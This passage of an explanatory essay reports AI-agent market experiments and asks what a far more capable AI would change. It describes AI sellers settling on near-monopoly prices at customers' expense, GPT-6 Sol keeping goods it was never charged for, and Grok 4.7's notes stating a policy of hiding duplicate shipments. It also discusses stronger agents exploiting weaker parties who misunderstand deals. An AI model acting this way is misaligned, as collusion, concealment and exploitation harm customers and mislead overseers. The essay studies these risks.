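Each unit cost 1 to make. Under ordinary competition, each seller would have charged 1.33 and made a profit of about 0.08. A single owner of all four businesses would have charged 2.05 and made about 0.20 from each. Lee measured how much of the difference between those two profits the sellers gained. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal, gained 79% of it. Four copies of a small Gemini model gained 72%, and four copies of a DeepSeek model gained 24%.

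High prices are hard to sustain because each seller can gain by undercutting the others. If three sellers charge 2.05 and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and the others' falls to 0.08. In markets where different models competed, Gemini opened with the highest prices and its rivals charged a few cents less. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. DeepSeek earned the most in these markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 nano.

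Lee used each company's cheapest model to keep the models roughly equal in ability, so this did not test strong models against weak ones. Gemini raised the price for everyone but collected less than the sellers that followed it, which shows that a model's tendencies can determine who profits even when ability is similar.

The customers in Lee's market were simulated by a formula and could not bargain or retaliate, but they could decline to buy. About 2% of them bought nothing at the competitive price, compared with 24% at the single owner's price. In markets with four copies of GPT-5 nano, the sellers earned no more than they would have under ordinary competition, because their prices drifted so high that too many customers left. The fact that customers could leave therefore limited what the sellers could take, much as flight does in Thompson's model, but customers still paid far more than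 they would have in a competitive market.

### What a hyperhuman AI would change

The gaps in ability between these agents were small. Haiku could read every listing, compare prices and recognise a bad offer, even if it did so less well than Opus. Some gaps between models are much larger. Grok 4.3 ended its solo year of vending with $35 of its original $500, while Grok 4.7 ended with over $10,000. But that gap is only in running one kind of business, and both models are far below Hall's hyperhuman AI.

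GPT-5.2 took about 65% of the surplus when it sold to GPT-5-mini. A much better bargainer could take more, but if the buyer could still refuse, the most it could take is 100%, which would leave a buyer that understood the deal no worse off than if it had refused. The greater danger is that the buyer would not understand the deal. Weak models already accept contracts that lose them money, and a hyperhuman AI might be able to get people to do the same.

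The experiments also removed the advantage of speed. Anthropic's market picked agents at random to act, Liang and Xu's negotiators took turns, and Lee's sellers all moved at the same time. An agent that thought much faster than the others would have had no more turns than they did. Outside an experiment, it might make a hundred offers, or buy everything of value, before a slower agent replied.

People also enforced the rules. When two agents in Project Deal agreed on a price, their owners exchanged the goods and Anthropic settled the payments, so neither agent could take the money and keep the goods. The simulations were stricter still, because their software allowed only certain moves. No agent had to trust a stronger one, so the experiments avoided the commitment problem that weakens bargains with an AI that is gaining power.

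In the vending tests, where enforcement was weaker, GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. This is some evidence that today's models will take what isn't theirs if nobody checks. However, the models may have treated the simulation as a game, and keeping an extra box of drinks is much less serious than taking over a power station.

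No agent in any of these experiments could seize a rival's computers, forcibly stop it from leaving, or proceed without its consent. Opus had to offer a price that Haiku would accept, so the results provide little evidence about whether a stronger agent would still trade if it could take what it wanted.
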